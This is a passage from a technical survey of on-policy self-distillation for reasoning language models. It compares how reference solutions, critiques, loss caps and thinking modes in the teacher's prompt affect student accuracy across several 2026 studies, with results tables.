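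All 24 versions of OPSD tried on Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, had a negative cosine with that direction, between −0.205 and −0.067. GRPO with thinking mode off had a positive cosine at every size. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, all the values were slightly positive, but none was clearly different from zero. The self-distillation gradients did have the low noise expected from dense scores. On a scale where zero means no variation between random seeds, they scored at most 0.05, while GRPO scored between 1.97 and 4.11.

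The negative cosine is evidence against the optimal-teacher assumption, but it doesn't show that the solution misleads the teacher. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a thinking teacher, the cosine was −0.160 with the right solution in the prompt, −0.157 with a solution to a different problem and −0.157 with no solution. A negative cosine at the start of training also doesn't predict failure. The same model's accuracy without thinking mode rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when it trained with the right solution. The test describes very small steps from the original model, and training moves the model much further.

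### Pull toward the supplied text

A teacher can be consistent without tracking success if it mainly prefers text that resembles its prompt. *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise the findings, the teacher followed the reference solution's path more closely than correctness, and much of its supervision fell on punctuation and common function words. Its loss per token was indistinguishable between correct and incorrect rollouts. Such a teacher would correct a student throughout a solution that takes a different route, as happens at step C in the running example.

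*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) supports the point about function words. The vocabulary entries with the largest total divergence included punctuation marks, the word "the", math formatting symbols, and openers such as "Let" and "So". These totals partly reflect how common the entries are, since a small disagreement adds up over many occurrences.

Disagreement is also concentrated in a small share of tokens. Du and colleagues found that the 3.08% of tokens with a score of at least 1 in magnitude accounted for 51.78% of the total. The scores of π+ would also be concentrated, so concentration alone is not a fault. It is a problem when the large scores reflect a change of wording instead of a change in the chance of success.

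One remedy is to subtract whatever the teacher would do with any solution in its prompt. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) runs the teacher twice over each rollout, once with a correct attempt y⁺ from the same group and once with an incorrect attempt y⁻. The score of token y after prefix h is

log π(y|h, y⁺) − log π(y|h, y⁻).

If both attempts make the teacher terser, or more likely to mention a solution, that effect cancels. The formula has the same form as the two-sided ideal score, log(q₁/q₀), but uses one sampled success and one sampled failure in place of the two distributions. As in RLSD, the verifier still determines whether a rollout's tokens gain or lose credit, and the contrast changes only the amount.

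The method assumes that the two texts differ mainly in correctness, but two attempts at a problem usually also differ in approach, notation and length, and those differences remain in the score. It also needs a group with both correct and incorrect attempts, so it can't help with a problem the student never solves. Nguyen and colleagues' AIME score had the same form, and its texts also differed in more than correctness. The helpful explanation hid some of the numbers and often gave formatting advice, while the wrong one stated its numbers. Their chance-level result is a reason for caution about contrasts of this kind, though it doesn't directly test RLCSD with real attempts.

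### Taking the direction from the student's own belief

*Can We Trust the Teacher?*, by Li and colleagues, splits the teacher's error into a judgment error and a preference error, and concludes that the teacher should not decide which steps are good. Applying the verifier's sign to a whole rollout avoids the teacher's errors but penalizes every useful step in a failed attempt. The paper's method, Decoupled Credit Self-Distillation (DCSD), takes the direction of each step's credit from the student and its size from the student's internal activations. It uses the teacher only to divide the credit among tokens.

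The program first cuts a rollout into steps at points where the activations change sharply. At each boundary it appends a fixed request for the final answer. The student writes nothing, and the program just records the probability of the correct answer a⁺ and of several wrong candidates. The belief margin at boundary k is

Mₖ = log P(a⁺) − log Σ P(a),

where the sum runs over the wrong candidates. A step that raises the margin by more than a threshold gets positive credit, and one that lowers it by more than a threshold gets negative credit. For smaller changes the step keeps the sign of the rollout's advantage.

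In the derivative exercise, suppose the candidates are 14 and 8, and the student initially gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, for a margin of −0.85. After the correct line f′(x) = 6x + 2, the probabilities might be equal, which raises the margin to zero. After the slip, "f′(2) = 6 + 2", they might be 0.05 and 0.95, which lowers the margin to −2.94. The correct line therefore earns credit even though the attempt fails, and the slip is penalized. GRPO and RLSD would penalize both lines.

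If the student's belief in the correct answer equalled its chance of success, the change in margin would be the change in log-odds that the two-sided ideal score measures. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is right whenever the gap between the two changes is smaller than the threshold. That condition may not hold, because the probe measures the student's immediate guess, whereas V allows the student to keep reasoning. A good substitution early in a long proof may greatly improve the student's chance of success without improving its immediate guess. The probe is probably most reliable near the end of a solution, or on problems short enough for the student to guess the answer partway through.

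The size of a step's credit depends on how much new information the step adds to the activations, relative to the most informative step in the rollout. The argument for this is weaker. Under a particular model of how activations carry evidence, the information gain sets an upper limit on how much a step can change the chance of success. A step with a high limit gets large credit even if its actual effect is far smaller, so a novel but irrelevant digression could get more credit than a short, decisive line.

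The teacher then divides a step's credit among the step's tokens but cannot change the total or the sign. Both kinds of teacher error therefore have much less influence. The solution in the teacher's prompt also has much less influence, because the belief margin requires only the final answer. If all the rollouts for a problem fail, every credit is zero, as in GRPO.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and scored it on six mathematics benchmarks, weighting each by its number of problems:

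| Training method | Overall | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 88.1 | 54.2 |
| OPSD | 80.1 | 88.6 | 46.7 |
| RLSD | 83.9 | 91.0 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 84.7 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| DCSD | 88.6 | 96.0 | 57.5 |

The overall lead comes mostly from MATH-500, which contains about three quarters of the problems. In a separate evaluation in the paper, DCSD scored 93.6% on that benchmark, which would reduce its lead over GRPO from 3.8 points to 1.4. In that evaluation, DCSD beat RLCSD by an average of four points across the six benchmarks, and its responses were 6% shorter. On five benchmarks with images, it scored 61.1% overall, compared with 58.2% for RLSD, though it did worse on one that requires close visual inspection.

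The belief probe overrode the verifier's direction for only about 6% of tokens, so DCSD mostly behaves like GRPO with unequal credit. Li and colleagues report that DCSD's predictions agree more closely with those of a 32-billion-parameter model given the same context, which they use as a stand-in for the ideal teacher. But a larger model with an answer in its prompt is not π+. DCSD's disagreement with the larger model was almost the same when both saw the correct answer (9.95%) as when both saw a wrong one (9.89%), so this comparison measures resemblance to a stronger model more than whether the scores track success.

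### Finding the mistake before scoring it

DCSD works around the teacher's poor judgment, while another remedy tries to improve that judgment by letting the teacher reason before it scores. Finding a mistake requires comparing the student's attempt with the solution until the two conflict, and a single scoring pass may not do enough computation for that. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* tested this idea on incorrect rollouts in which one model had marked the mistaken sentences and two others had agreed.

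The experiment measured how much a text in the teacher's prompt changed the probability of the student's tokens just after the first mistake, compared with stretches after correct sentences in the same rollout. The difference is given in standard deviations, after subtracting the effect of a similar text about a different problem. Negative values mean that the teacher discourages the student from continuing with the error, as π+ would if turning back improved the chance of success.

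| Student, acting as its own teacher | Text in the teacher's prompt | Logic puzzles | Mathematics, easier | Mathematics, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Reference solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| | Its own critique | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| | Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| OLMo, 7B | Reference solution | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| | Its own critique | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
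| | Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.29 | −0.59 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, 32B | Reference solution | −0.41 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| | Its own critique | −0.01 | −0.39 | −0.42 |
| | Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.43 | −0.50 | −0.62 |

With a reference solution, eight of the nine values are small. The exception is the largest model on logic puzzles, where the solution worked about as well as a critique by GPT-5.2. For the smallest model on harder mathematics, the solution made the student's error more likely. Results from small models may therefore understate how much a reference solution helps a strong model.

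Each critic received the same reference solution as the teacher, and its critique quoted the sentences it marked as wrong and explained why. The large effects come from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than any of the students, so they reflect its ability as well as the benefit of writing a critique. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of rollouts, compared with 18% to 21% for the smallest student. Comparing a model's own critique with the solution alone is fairer, and it shows a slight benefit for the smallest model and a substantial one for the largest model in mathematics.

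On logic puzzles with the smallest model as teacher, the full critique gave a value of −0.62, the explanation alone −0.47 and the quotation alone −0.16. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the quotation alone made the error more likely (+0.21), perhaps because repeating a sentence in the prompt leads the model to produce similar text. With a full critique on logic puzzles, the teacher's most likely next token was a word like "Wait" or "However" at 23.9% of the positions examined after mistakes and 7.7% of those after correct sentences. With a reference solution, the figure was 4.9% in both cases.

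Where the context changes the teacher's predictions also seems to matter for training. In its comparison of 16 kinds of context, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that the best ones changed the teacher's predictions more at the student's erroneous steps than elsewhere. Choosing a context by this difference produced better students than choosing at random, while picking the one with the largest reverse KL could select a misleading context.

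One training experiment gave the teacher a frozen critic's step-by-step comments on the student's reasoning. Students trained this way scored 16.11 points higher than those trained with GRPO and 5.27 points higher than those trained with reference solutions in the teacher's prompt (both Avg@12). The critiques changed the teacher's token scores mainly where the reasoning failed. A reference solution affected the score of every token, even in correct steps, because a different derivation uses different words.

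*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* provides small-scale evidence for the same conclusion. After 100 steps on 320 logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with critiques did better on unfamiliar problems than one trained with GRPO or with reference solutions. The student's own critiques gave most of the benefit of GPT-5.2's, and writing them added only 6% to the time per step. Critiques also helped without any training. The 32-billion-parameter model restarted its failed attempts at the first sentence its critique had flagged, with the relevant comment inserted there. On 19 problems it had failed in all eight attempts, 9.3% of the new samples were correct, compared with 4.3% when it restarted at a fixed point with only a general prompt to correct itself. Some of that gain may come from restarting at a better place.

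Unlike RLCSD and DCSD, critiques can provide a signal when every attempt at a problem has failed, so they keep the main advantage of a known solution over π+. But they depend on a critic that can find the real mistake and explain it correctly. Nguyen and colleagues' concern about feedback written for the rollout it scores fully applies, since a critique has to describe the attempt to be useful. If the critic wrongly objects to a sound step, the teacher will probably penalize that step as it would a real mistake, and we can't tell the two apart from the student's text.

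## How much of the improvement comes from the solution

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a thinking teacher that saw only the problem, and the student's average on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 60.3%. A gain over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the student learned from the solution. In several recipes, including the original OPSD, the teacher runs in thinking mode while the student does not. A worked solution in the prompt also changes how the teacher writes, including its notation, the size of its steps and where it stops.

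The token score can show these effects separately. Let T be the teacher's probability for a token with the right solution in its prompt, T′ its probability with a worked solution to another problem, N its probability with no reference, and S the student's. Then

log T − log S = (log T − log T′) + (log T′ − log N) + (log N − log S).

The difference between T and T′ is the effect of having the right solution instead of an unrelated one. The difference between T′ and N is the effect of having any worked solution in the prompt. It would be zero for a perfect Bayesian reader, who would ignore an unrelated solution. The difference between N and S comes from the thinking mode and, once training has begun, from changes in the student. Shrestha and Tessier use a simpler split, between the effect of the reference and everything else.

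Each effect needs its own control. Trainers can replace the solution with one from another problem, leave the reference out, or give teacher and student the same thinking mode. With no reference and the same mode, teacher and student start out identical, so the loss is zero and the student should learn nothing.

### Another problem's solution

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) replaced each reference with a different problem and its worked solution. They told the teacher in the prompt that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. They otherwise followed OPSD, and they call the result OP²SD. The table shows Avg@12 on AIME 2024 and the average across three competitions. The student never used thinking mode in training.

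| Qwen3 model | Teacher's mode | AIME 2024: untrained | Right solution | Another problem's | Average of three: untrained | Right solution | Another problem's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Thinking | 49.9 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| 4 billion | Direct | 23.2 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| 8 billion | Direct | 28.5 | 45.0 | 55.8 | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

"Direct" means thinking mode is off. The unrelated solution did as well as the right one for the smallest model and ten points better for the largest. In the main runs, filler tokens separated the prompt from the response, which shifted the positions at which the models scored the text. When Ichihara and colleagues moved the filler to the front for the 4-billion-parameter model, the average score fell to 20.0 with the right solution and rose to 30.8 with the unrelated one.

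They then varied the context for the 4-billion-parameter model, again with thinking off for both roles:

| Text in the teacher's prompt besides the problem | Average of three competitions |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| A trivial example, 1 + 1 = 2 | 4.3 |
| The final answer | 15.3 |
| Worked physics problems | 15.9 |
| The right solution | 23.1 |
| One unrelated mathematics problem, long solution | 26.0 |
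| Many unrelated mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| One unrelated mathematics problem, short solution | 28.5 |
| The same short solution with an error in it | 29.6 |

The best context was a single solved problem, repeated throughout training, whose solution contains a mistake and gives 81 instead of 79. Each row is one training run, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the correct solution clearly isn't necessary for a gain in this setting. Matching the branch of mathematics didn't matter either. On algebra problems, worked examples from algebra and from geometry gave nearly the same result once one borderline problem was left out.

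Ichihara and colleagues take the physics result as a sign that mathematical content, or something associated with it, matters. Formatting explains at least part of the result, because only about half of the physics-trained student's responses contained a validly formatted answer, compared with 90% to 95% for the student trained with mathematics. Among validly formatted answers on AIME 2024, 41% of the physics student's were correct, compared with 35% of the mathematics student's. Unformatted answers probably come more often from hard problems, which makes this comparison favor the physics student, but its problem was largely that it often didn't finish. The student trained with the trivial example had a similar problem, writing 19,000 tokens on average while the others wrote 6,000 to 7,000.

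### A loss that can push the student away from its teacher

The teacher with no extra text should have produced no training signal, yet the table shows that its student lost nearly all its ability. A likely explanation is the cap on how much each vocabulary entry can contribute to the loss. Ichihara and colleagues set it at 0.05 for the smallest model, 10⁻⁶ for the 4-billion-parameter model and 10⁻⁷ for the largest. According to Qiu and Agarwal, the released OPSD scripts for direct mode also contain the two smaller values.

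In the derivative example, the bracket contributes 0.53 to the forward KL and the plus sign contributes −0.16. With a cap of 10⁻⁶, the bracket's contribution stays at the cap under small changes to the student's probabilities, so only the plus sign's contribution can change. If the student raises the plus sign's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, that contribution falls to −0.18, so the capped loss is lower when the student makes the mistake more often. A cap of 0.05 has the same effect at this token but leaves small disagreements untouched, whereas a cap of 10⁻⁶ clips almost all of them.

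This follows from the formula if the cap limits contributions only from above, as Qiu and Agarwal describe it. None of these papers tests this explanation, but it would account for the collapse. Rounding differences between two nominally identical models can exceed such a small cap, and the loss then reinforces any drift.

It would also fit the results of Shrestha and Tessier, who used a cap of 10⁻⁷ with direct teachers. On mathematics, their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 59.5% with the right solution and 67.6% with a solution to another problem. Its log probabilities moved slightly against the direction in which the right solution had moved the teacher's (a cosine of −0.23). The smallest student's also moved against that direction (−0.14), but the 4-billion-parameter student's moved with it (+0.30). The 8-billion-parameter student's predictions also became much more certain during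 training, almost identically with either solution. Greater certainty can raise the average score of sampled responses even if the student learns no new mathematics.

Qiu and Agarwal used a cap of 0.05 at every size and found no such gains. When neither role used thinking mode, training with the right solution lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 16.1% to 15.2% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 18.4% to 17.3%. The large advantage of unrelated solutions at these sizes may therefore reflect the capped loss more than the imitation of an informed teacher.

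Shrestha and Tessier used a penalty on repeated text only when evaluating students of direct teachers, so these students' scores are not strictly comparable with the untrained model's 35.6%. The penalty was the same for both kinds of solution, so it does not affect the comparison between them. On science questions, the two kinds of solution gave nearly the same result at this size (53.3% and 53.7%).

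### A teacher that thinks

Qiu and Agarwal's main experiment varied the thinking mode of the teacher, the student during training, and the student at test time. Every teacher saw the correct solution. The table gives the change after 100 training steps relative to the untrained model, in percentage points, averaged over five competitions and three training runs.

| Teacher | Student in training | Tested directly: 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Tested in thinking mode: 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
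|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | −2.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Direct | Thinking | −3.4 | −6.1 | −5.4 | −35.0 | −32.9 | −9.0 |
| Thinking | Direct | −0.2 | +12.6 | +17.7 | +5.3 | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Thinking | Thinking | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −3.3 |

The only large gains came from a thinking teacher and a direct student. Qiu and Agarwal then repeated that combination with a teacher that saw only the problem:

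| Qwen3 model | Tested directly: untrained | With solution | Problem only | Tested in thinking mode: untrained | With solution | Problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| 4 billion | 16.1 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| 8 billion | 18.4 | 36.1 | 44.7 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

In a direct test, the problem-only teacher's students finished 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points ahead of the informed teacher's students, although the true difference in the 1.4-point case could be zero. At step 20, the informed teacher's students led by 1 to 2 points, but every student still scored below the untrained model.

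Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage. The 4-billion-parameter model already scored 60.4% in thinking mode, so a direct student that rises from 16.1% to 43.9% is recovering part of an existing ability. The method uses no known solution, and the teacher does not approximate π+, because π+ is the direct student's own behaviour when it succeeds.

The smallest model's results in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments fit the same explanation. Its teacher also used thinking mode. The student averaged 41.0% over three competitions when the teacher's prompt contained only the problem, 40.5% when the correct solution was added, and 39.4% when just the final answer was added. When both teacher and student used thinking mode, the gain on AIME 2024 disappeared (49.2%, compared with 49.9% before training).

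Shrestha and Tessier's results partly conflict with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that the solution is harmful when direct students are trained with thinking teachers and tested directly. In the same setting, Shrestha and Tessier found that the solution made little difference on mathematics at 8 billion parameters (59.4% with it and 60.3% without), but raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average from 48.5% to 57.5% and the smallest student's from 32.0% to 36.1%. On science questions, removing the solution did no harm at the two larger sizes and helped the smallest model.

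The two studies used different training problems. Shrestha and Tessier chose each checkpoint by its score on two test sets, while Qiu and Agarwal reported results at a fixed step. Shrestha and Tessier also trained each student only once, which matters because the gain from Qiu and Agarwal's problem-only teacher at 4 billion parameters had an interval of 22 to 37 points across runs. Qiu and Agarwal's three runs make their result more trustworthy, but they don't explain why the studies disagree.

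### Six versions of each solution

Zhang, Chow and colleagues make a finer comparison in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They built AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 problems, each with six texts that end in the same answer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student directly under a thinking teacher, then tested it in thinking mode. Gains are in percentage points over the untrained model on 384 held-out problems, after 100 steps.

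| Text in the teacher's prompt | Average length in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Final answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Training without any reference produces more than half of the best gain. Using the polished solution adds 1.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. Taken alone, this difference is statistically significant, but with six comparisons at least one is fairly likely to appear significant by chance, and this one is no longer significant after correcting for that. On three outside competitions after 50 steps, the student trained without a reference gained 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the student trained with the polished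 solution and 2.3 for the student trained with the full trace.

Gains were largest on problems the model had failed in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. This was also true without a reference, so the improvement again seems to come from an ability the model already had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning from a thinking teacher changes parameters that both modes share.

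The reference helped more in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 steps, training with the full trace scored two points higher than training without a reference. After 100 steps, all the students in this comparison had fallen below the untrained model, but the full-trace student had lost the least.

These rankings depend on whether the student answers directly. When SmolLM3 did so, the full trace went from a two-point advantage to a 10.6-point deficit. In direct mode, the Qwen student trained without a reference also beat the one trained with the full trace by 10.8 points. But it wrote longer responses, and the order reversed when Zhang and colleagues graded only the first 4,000 tokens. Part of what a direct student learns from a thinking teacher may therefore be to write more before answering.

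The student's mode in training mattered more than the choice of text. When the student wrote long thinking traces instead of short direct responses, performance fell instead of improving for all three texts tested in Qwen and for the full trace in SmolLM3. The training loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is only the opening of a long trace. Thinking mode, response length and the share of the response that received feedback therefore changed together, and the experiment cannot show which of them caused the reversal.

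In this study, training worked better when the reference text matched the problem. Replacing the polished solution with one of similar length for another problem lowered the student's score by 1.95 points, and doing the same with the key steps lowered it by 2.15. Each comparison used a single run, though both differences remain significant after correction. The student trained using the unrelated polished solution ended 1.63 points above the untrained model, about the same as with no reference.

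### When the right solution matters more

The strongest evidence that the solution's content matters comes from a method that needs no known solutions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) describes CANON, which samples 32 responses to each problem and finds the most common final answer. Of the responses with that answer, it puts the one with the highest average token probability in the teacher's prompt. The student learns to match the teacher on all 32 responses, including those with other answers. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from teacher and student to their midpoint. It cannot exceed log 2, and CANON does not cap individual entries.

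Only the teacher's context changed in this comparison. The model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without thinking mode. The tests were the 2023 AMC, a competition easier than the AIME, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Scores are Avg@32.

| Text in the teacher's prompt | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| Placeholder without content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
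| Most common answer only | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| Another problem's consensus solution | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| The problem's own consensus solution | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| A solution checked against the true answer | 76.9 | 62.5 |

The placeholder has almost no effect, as one would expect when teacher and student are otherwise nearly identical. An unrelated solution produces a little over a third of the gain that the problem's own consensus solution does, so nearly two thirds of that gain depends on having text about the right problem. The quality of the text also matters. When the most common answer was wrong but at least half the responses agreed on it, accuracy fell by three points on average, though this covers only 41 cases across three models.

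Gkountouras and colleagues took the checked solutions from the model itself. They sampled up to 512 more responses per problem and kept the most confident correct one, so these solutions closely resemble the successful attempts that HSD uses. For 8 of 83 AMC problems and 19 of 198 GPQA questions, no response was correct, so they used the consensus solution instead.

The main limitation is that the student trained on the same problems it was tested on. A teacher given the solution to a test problem can make the correct answer more likely without improving the student's reasoning, and this is easiest when the answer is one of four letters. Checked solutions had a smaller advantage on a different test. After training on AMC problems alone, the student reached 49.9% on GPQA with checked solutions and 48.9% with its own consensus. Both scores are five or six points above the untrained model's,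 so some of the learning carries over to new problems. But the comparison with another problem's solution covers only the trained problems, so it is unknown how much of the transferred gain depends on using the solution to the right problem.

The results below are from the studies that compared the right solution with an unrelated one. For CANON, the right solution is the problem's own consensus solution.

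| Study and student | Teacher's mode | Cap on each entry | Advantage of the right solution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, 8B | Direct | 10⁻⁷ | −10.3 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, mathematics | Direct | 10⁻⁷ | −8.1 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, 4B | Direct | 10⁻⁶ | −3.0 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, 1.7B | Thinking | 0.05 | −0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B, polished solution | Thinking | 0.05 | +2.0 |
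| Gkountouras and colleagues, 4B, AMC | Direct | None | +6.6 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, 4B, GPQA | Direct | None | +6.9 |

The advantage of the right solution is negative with the tiny caps, close to zero with the moderate one and positive with no cap, as one would expect if a tiny cap turns imitation into something else. But the studies also differ in model size, training problems and tests, and much of CANON's advantage may come from testing on the training problems. The direct way to settle whether the cap explains the difference would be to train on one dataset with several caps and both kinds of solution, then test on new problems. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen3 models, which sometimes improve even under a random training signal.

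### What the teacher knows and what the student gets

Qiu and Agarwal also followed the solution from the teacher's prompt to the student's behaviour, to find where its value is lost. On the hard problems described earlier, which each model had repeatedly failed, the thinking teacher solved less than 3% when it saw only the problem and 41% to 64% when it saw the solution, so the value is not lost in the teacher's own answers. When the teacher saw another problem's solution instead, it solved less than 2%. Yet Ichihara and colleagues found that students trained well when the teacher was given another problem's solution, so a context can make a teacher useful to the student without helping the teacher solve the problem.

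The solution also helped the teacher recover from a student's mistake. Given an attempt cut off just after an error, the teacher reached a valid solution 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% to 66.0% with only the problem in its prompt. It could have done this by solving the problem afresh without identifying the mistake, so Qiu and Agarwal asked it whether partial attempts were correct so far. With the solution in its prompt, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Some of these failures were responses without a readable verdict, but judging every attempt correct would still have been more accurate overall.

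A model can score tokens without stating a verdict, so they also tested the scores. Just before a known error, the student generated four continuations of 128 tokens each. π+ would rank these perfectly, because its token scores over a continuation add up to the change in log success value. The table gives the success rates after picking the continuation with the highest average token score and after picking the one to which the student assigned the highest probability.

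| Qwen3 model | Student's choice | Highest token score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| 4 billion | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 8 billion | 80.5 | 79.3 |

Only the smallest model shows a reliable benefit, and that benefit did not recur on a second set of problems. Useful alternative tokens seem to exist. At 135 positions where the 4-billion-parameter student and its training target preferred different tokens, always taking the better of the two would have raised success by an estimated 11.3 points. That figure may be too high because it comes from choosing the better of two noisy estimates. The harder problem is knowing which token to take, and a critic trained to do this did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.452).

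Better training targets did not solve the problem either. In a small pilot, a stronger model marked the student's error and wrote a repair instruction, and the teacher used the instruction and the solution to write a correction. Qiu and Agarwal kept only correct, self-contained corrections and fine-tuned students on them. The students became better at predicting such corrections but no better at making them. When they continued from an error in a new problem, they did worse than students trained with standard OPSD. The test had only 20 to 25 problems per model, most of which the untrained model could already solve.

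The substitute was attractive mainly because it still gives guidance on problems the student never solves. In mathematics, that guidance has done little to improve results. Ichihara and colleagues found 22 problems that the smallest model had failed in all 48 attempts. After training, it got three of 1,056 responses right on these problems, whether it had trained with the right solution, another problem's solution, or no reference.

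Qiu and Agarwal trained more intensively, going about 16 times over problems that each model had failed in 16 direct attempts. Afterwards the students succeeded in 3.2% to 7.2% of direct attempts and 61.7% to 78.2% of attempts in thinking mode. The models could therefore solve most of these problems in thinking mode but still had difficulty solving them directly. The problem sets were small and allowed only 6 to 30 updates, so longer training might do more. Facts that the model has never seen differ from these problems, because SDFT could teach them only through the content of the teacher's context.

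When teacher and student both use thinking mode, any gain must come from the solution in the prompt, because a teacher given only the problem produces no update. In this setting, standard OPSD lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Purified OPSD, which discounts what the teacher would predict from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 55.8% before training, 52.4% after training with the ordinary target, and 58.5% after training with the purified target, using the same KL loss for both. A teacher that has read a solution can therefore improve a student even when both use the same thinking mode, provided that training filters what the student copies from it.

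## Effects on long reasoning and self-correction

A student can copy an informed teacher's confidence. A model in thinking mode often writes "Wait" or "Maybe", checks a step and tries another route. Text that follows a worked solution rarely contains such doubts, because the answer has already been given. That is probably why a solution in the teacher's prompt lowers the probability of these words, as noted earlier. A student that matches such a teacher will express less doubt, but it has no solution in its own prompt, so it may need to check its work.

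π+ would keep any check that helps. Suppose the student has written the wrong answer, 8, in the derivative exercise. It continues with "Wait" 10% of the time and then corrects itself in half of those cases, but otherwise succeeds only 2% of the time. Its success value is 0.068, of which 0.05 comes from attempts that continue with "Wait". π+ therefore raises the probability of "Wait" from 10% to 74%, a score of +2.0. Where the student would succeed equally often with or without a check, the score is zero and the habit stays as it was.

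In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, a teacher with a reference solution favoured words like "Wait" no more often after a mistake than after a correct sentence. A teacher that compared the attempt with the solution might also predict "Wait" after a mistake.

### How a solution changes what the model writes

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved between an eighth and half of the time, varied the text in its prompt, and counted how often it used ten doubt words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

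| Text in the prompt besides the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words per response | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution in the prompt, the model wrote a seventh as much as it did with no solution and used a third as many doubt words per token. Without its reasoning trace, the solution was only about 640 tokens long and still raised accuracy to 78%, but the model expressed nearly as much doubt as it did with no solution. The drop in doubt must therefore depend on how much of the work the solution shows, not just on whether it is correct.

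Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Training on responses it wrote unaided lowered its AIME 2024 score only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on responses it wrote with the full solution in view lowered the AIME score to 20.2%, and the score on the easier MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. All the responses in both sets were correct, so the harm came from how the model wrote when it could see the solution. But those responses were also about a sixth as long, and may have left out steps the model needs when it works alone.

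Six of the same researchers better isolated the effect of the wording in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026). They told two Qwen models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. The evidence is weak because these drops amount to only two and four questions.

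On-policy training with SDPO also hurt performance. The DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40% when a frozen teacher had the full solution in its prompt, while GRPO raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning trace from the teacher's prompt made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. Using a teacher that slowly followed the student made the results worse, probably because of the same drift that occurs with live teachers.

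### Losses when the model has room to think

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five thinking models with worked solutions in the teacher's prompt. The teacher and student both used thinking mode. The table gives the average over three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with 16 samples per problem and up to 38,912 tokens per response.

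| Model | Untrained | After OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
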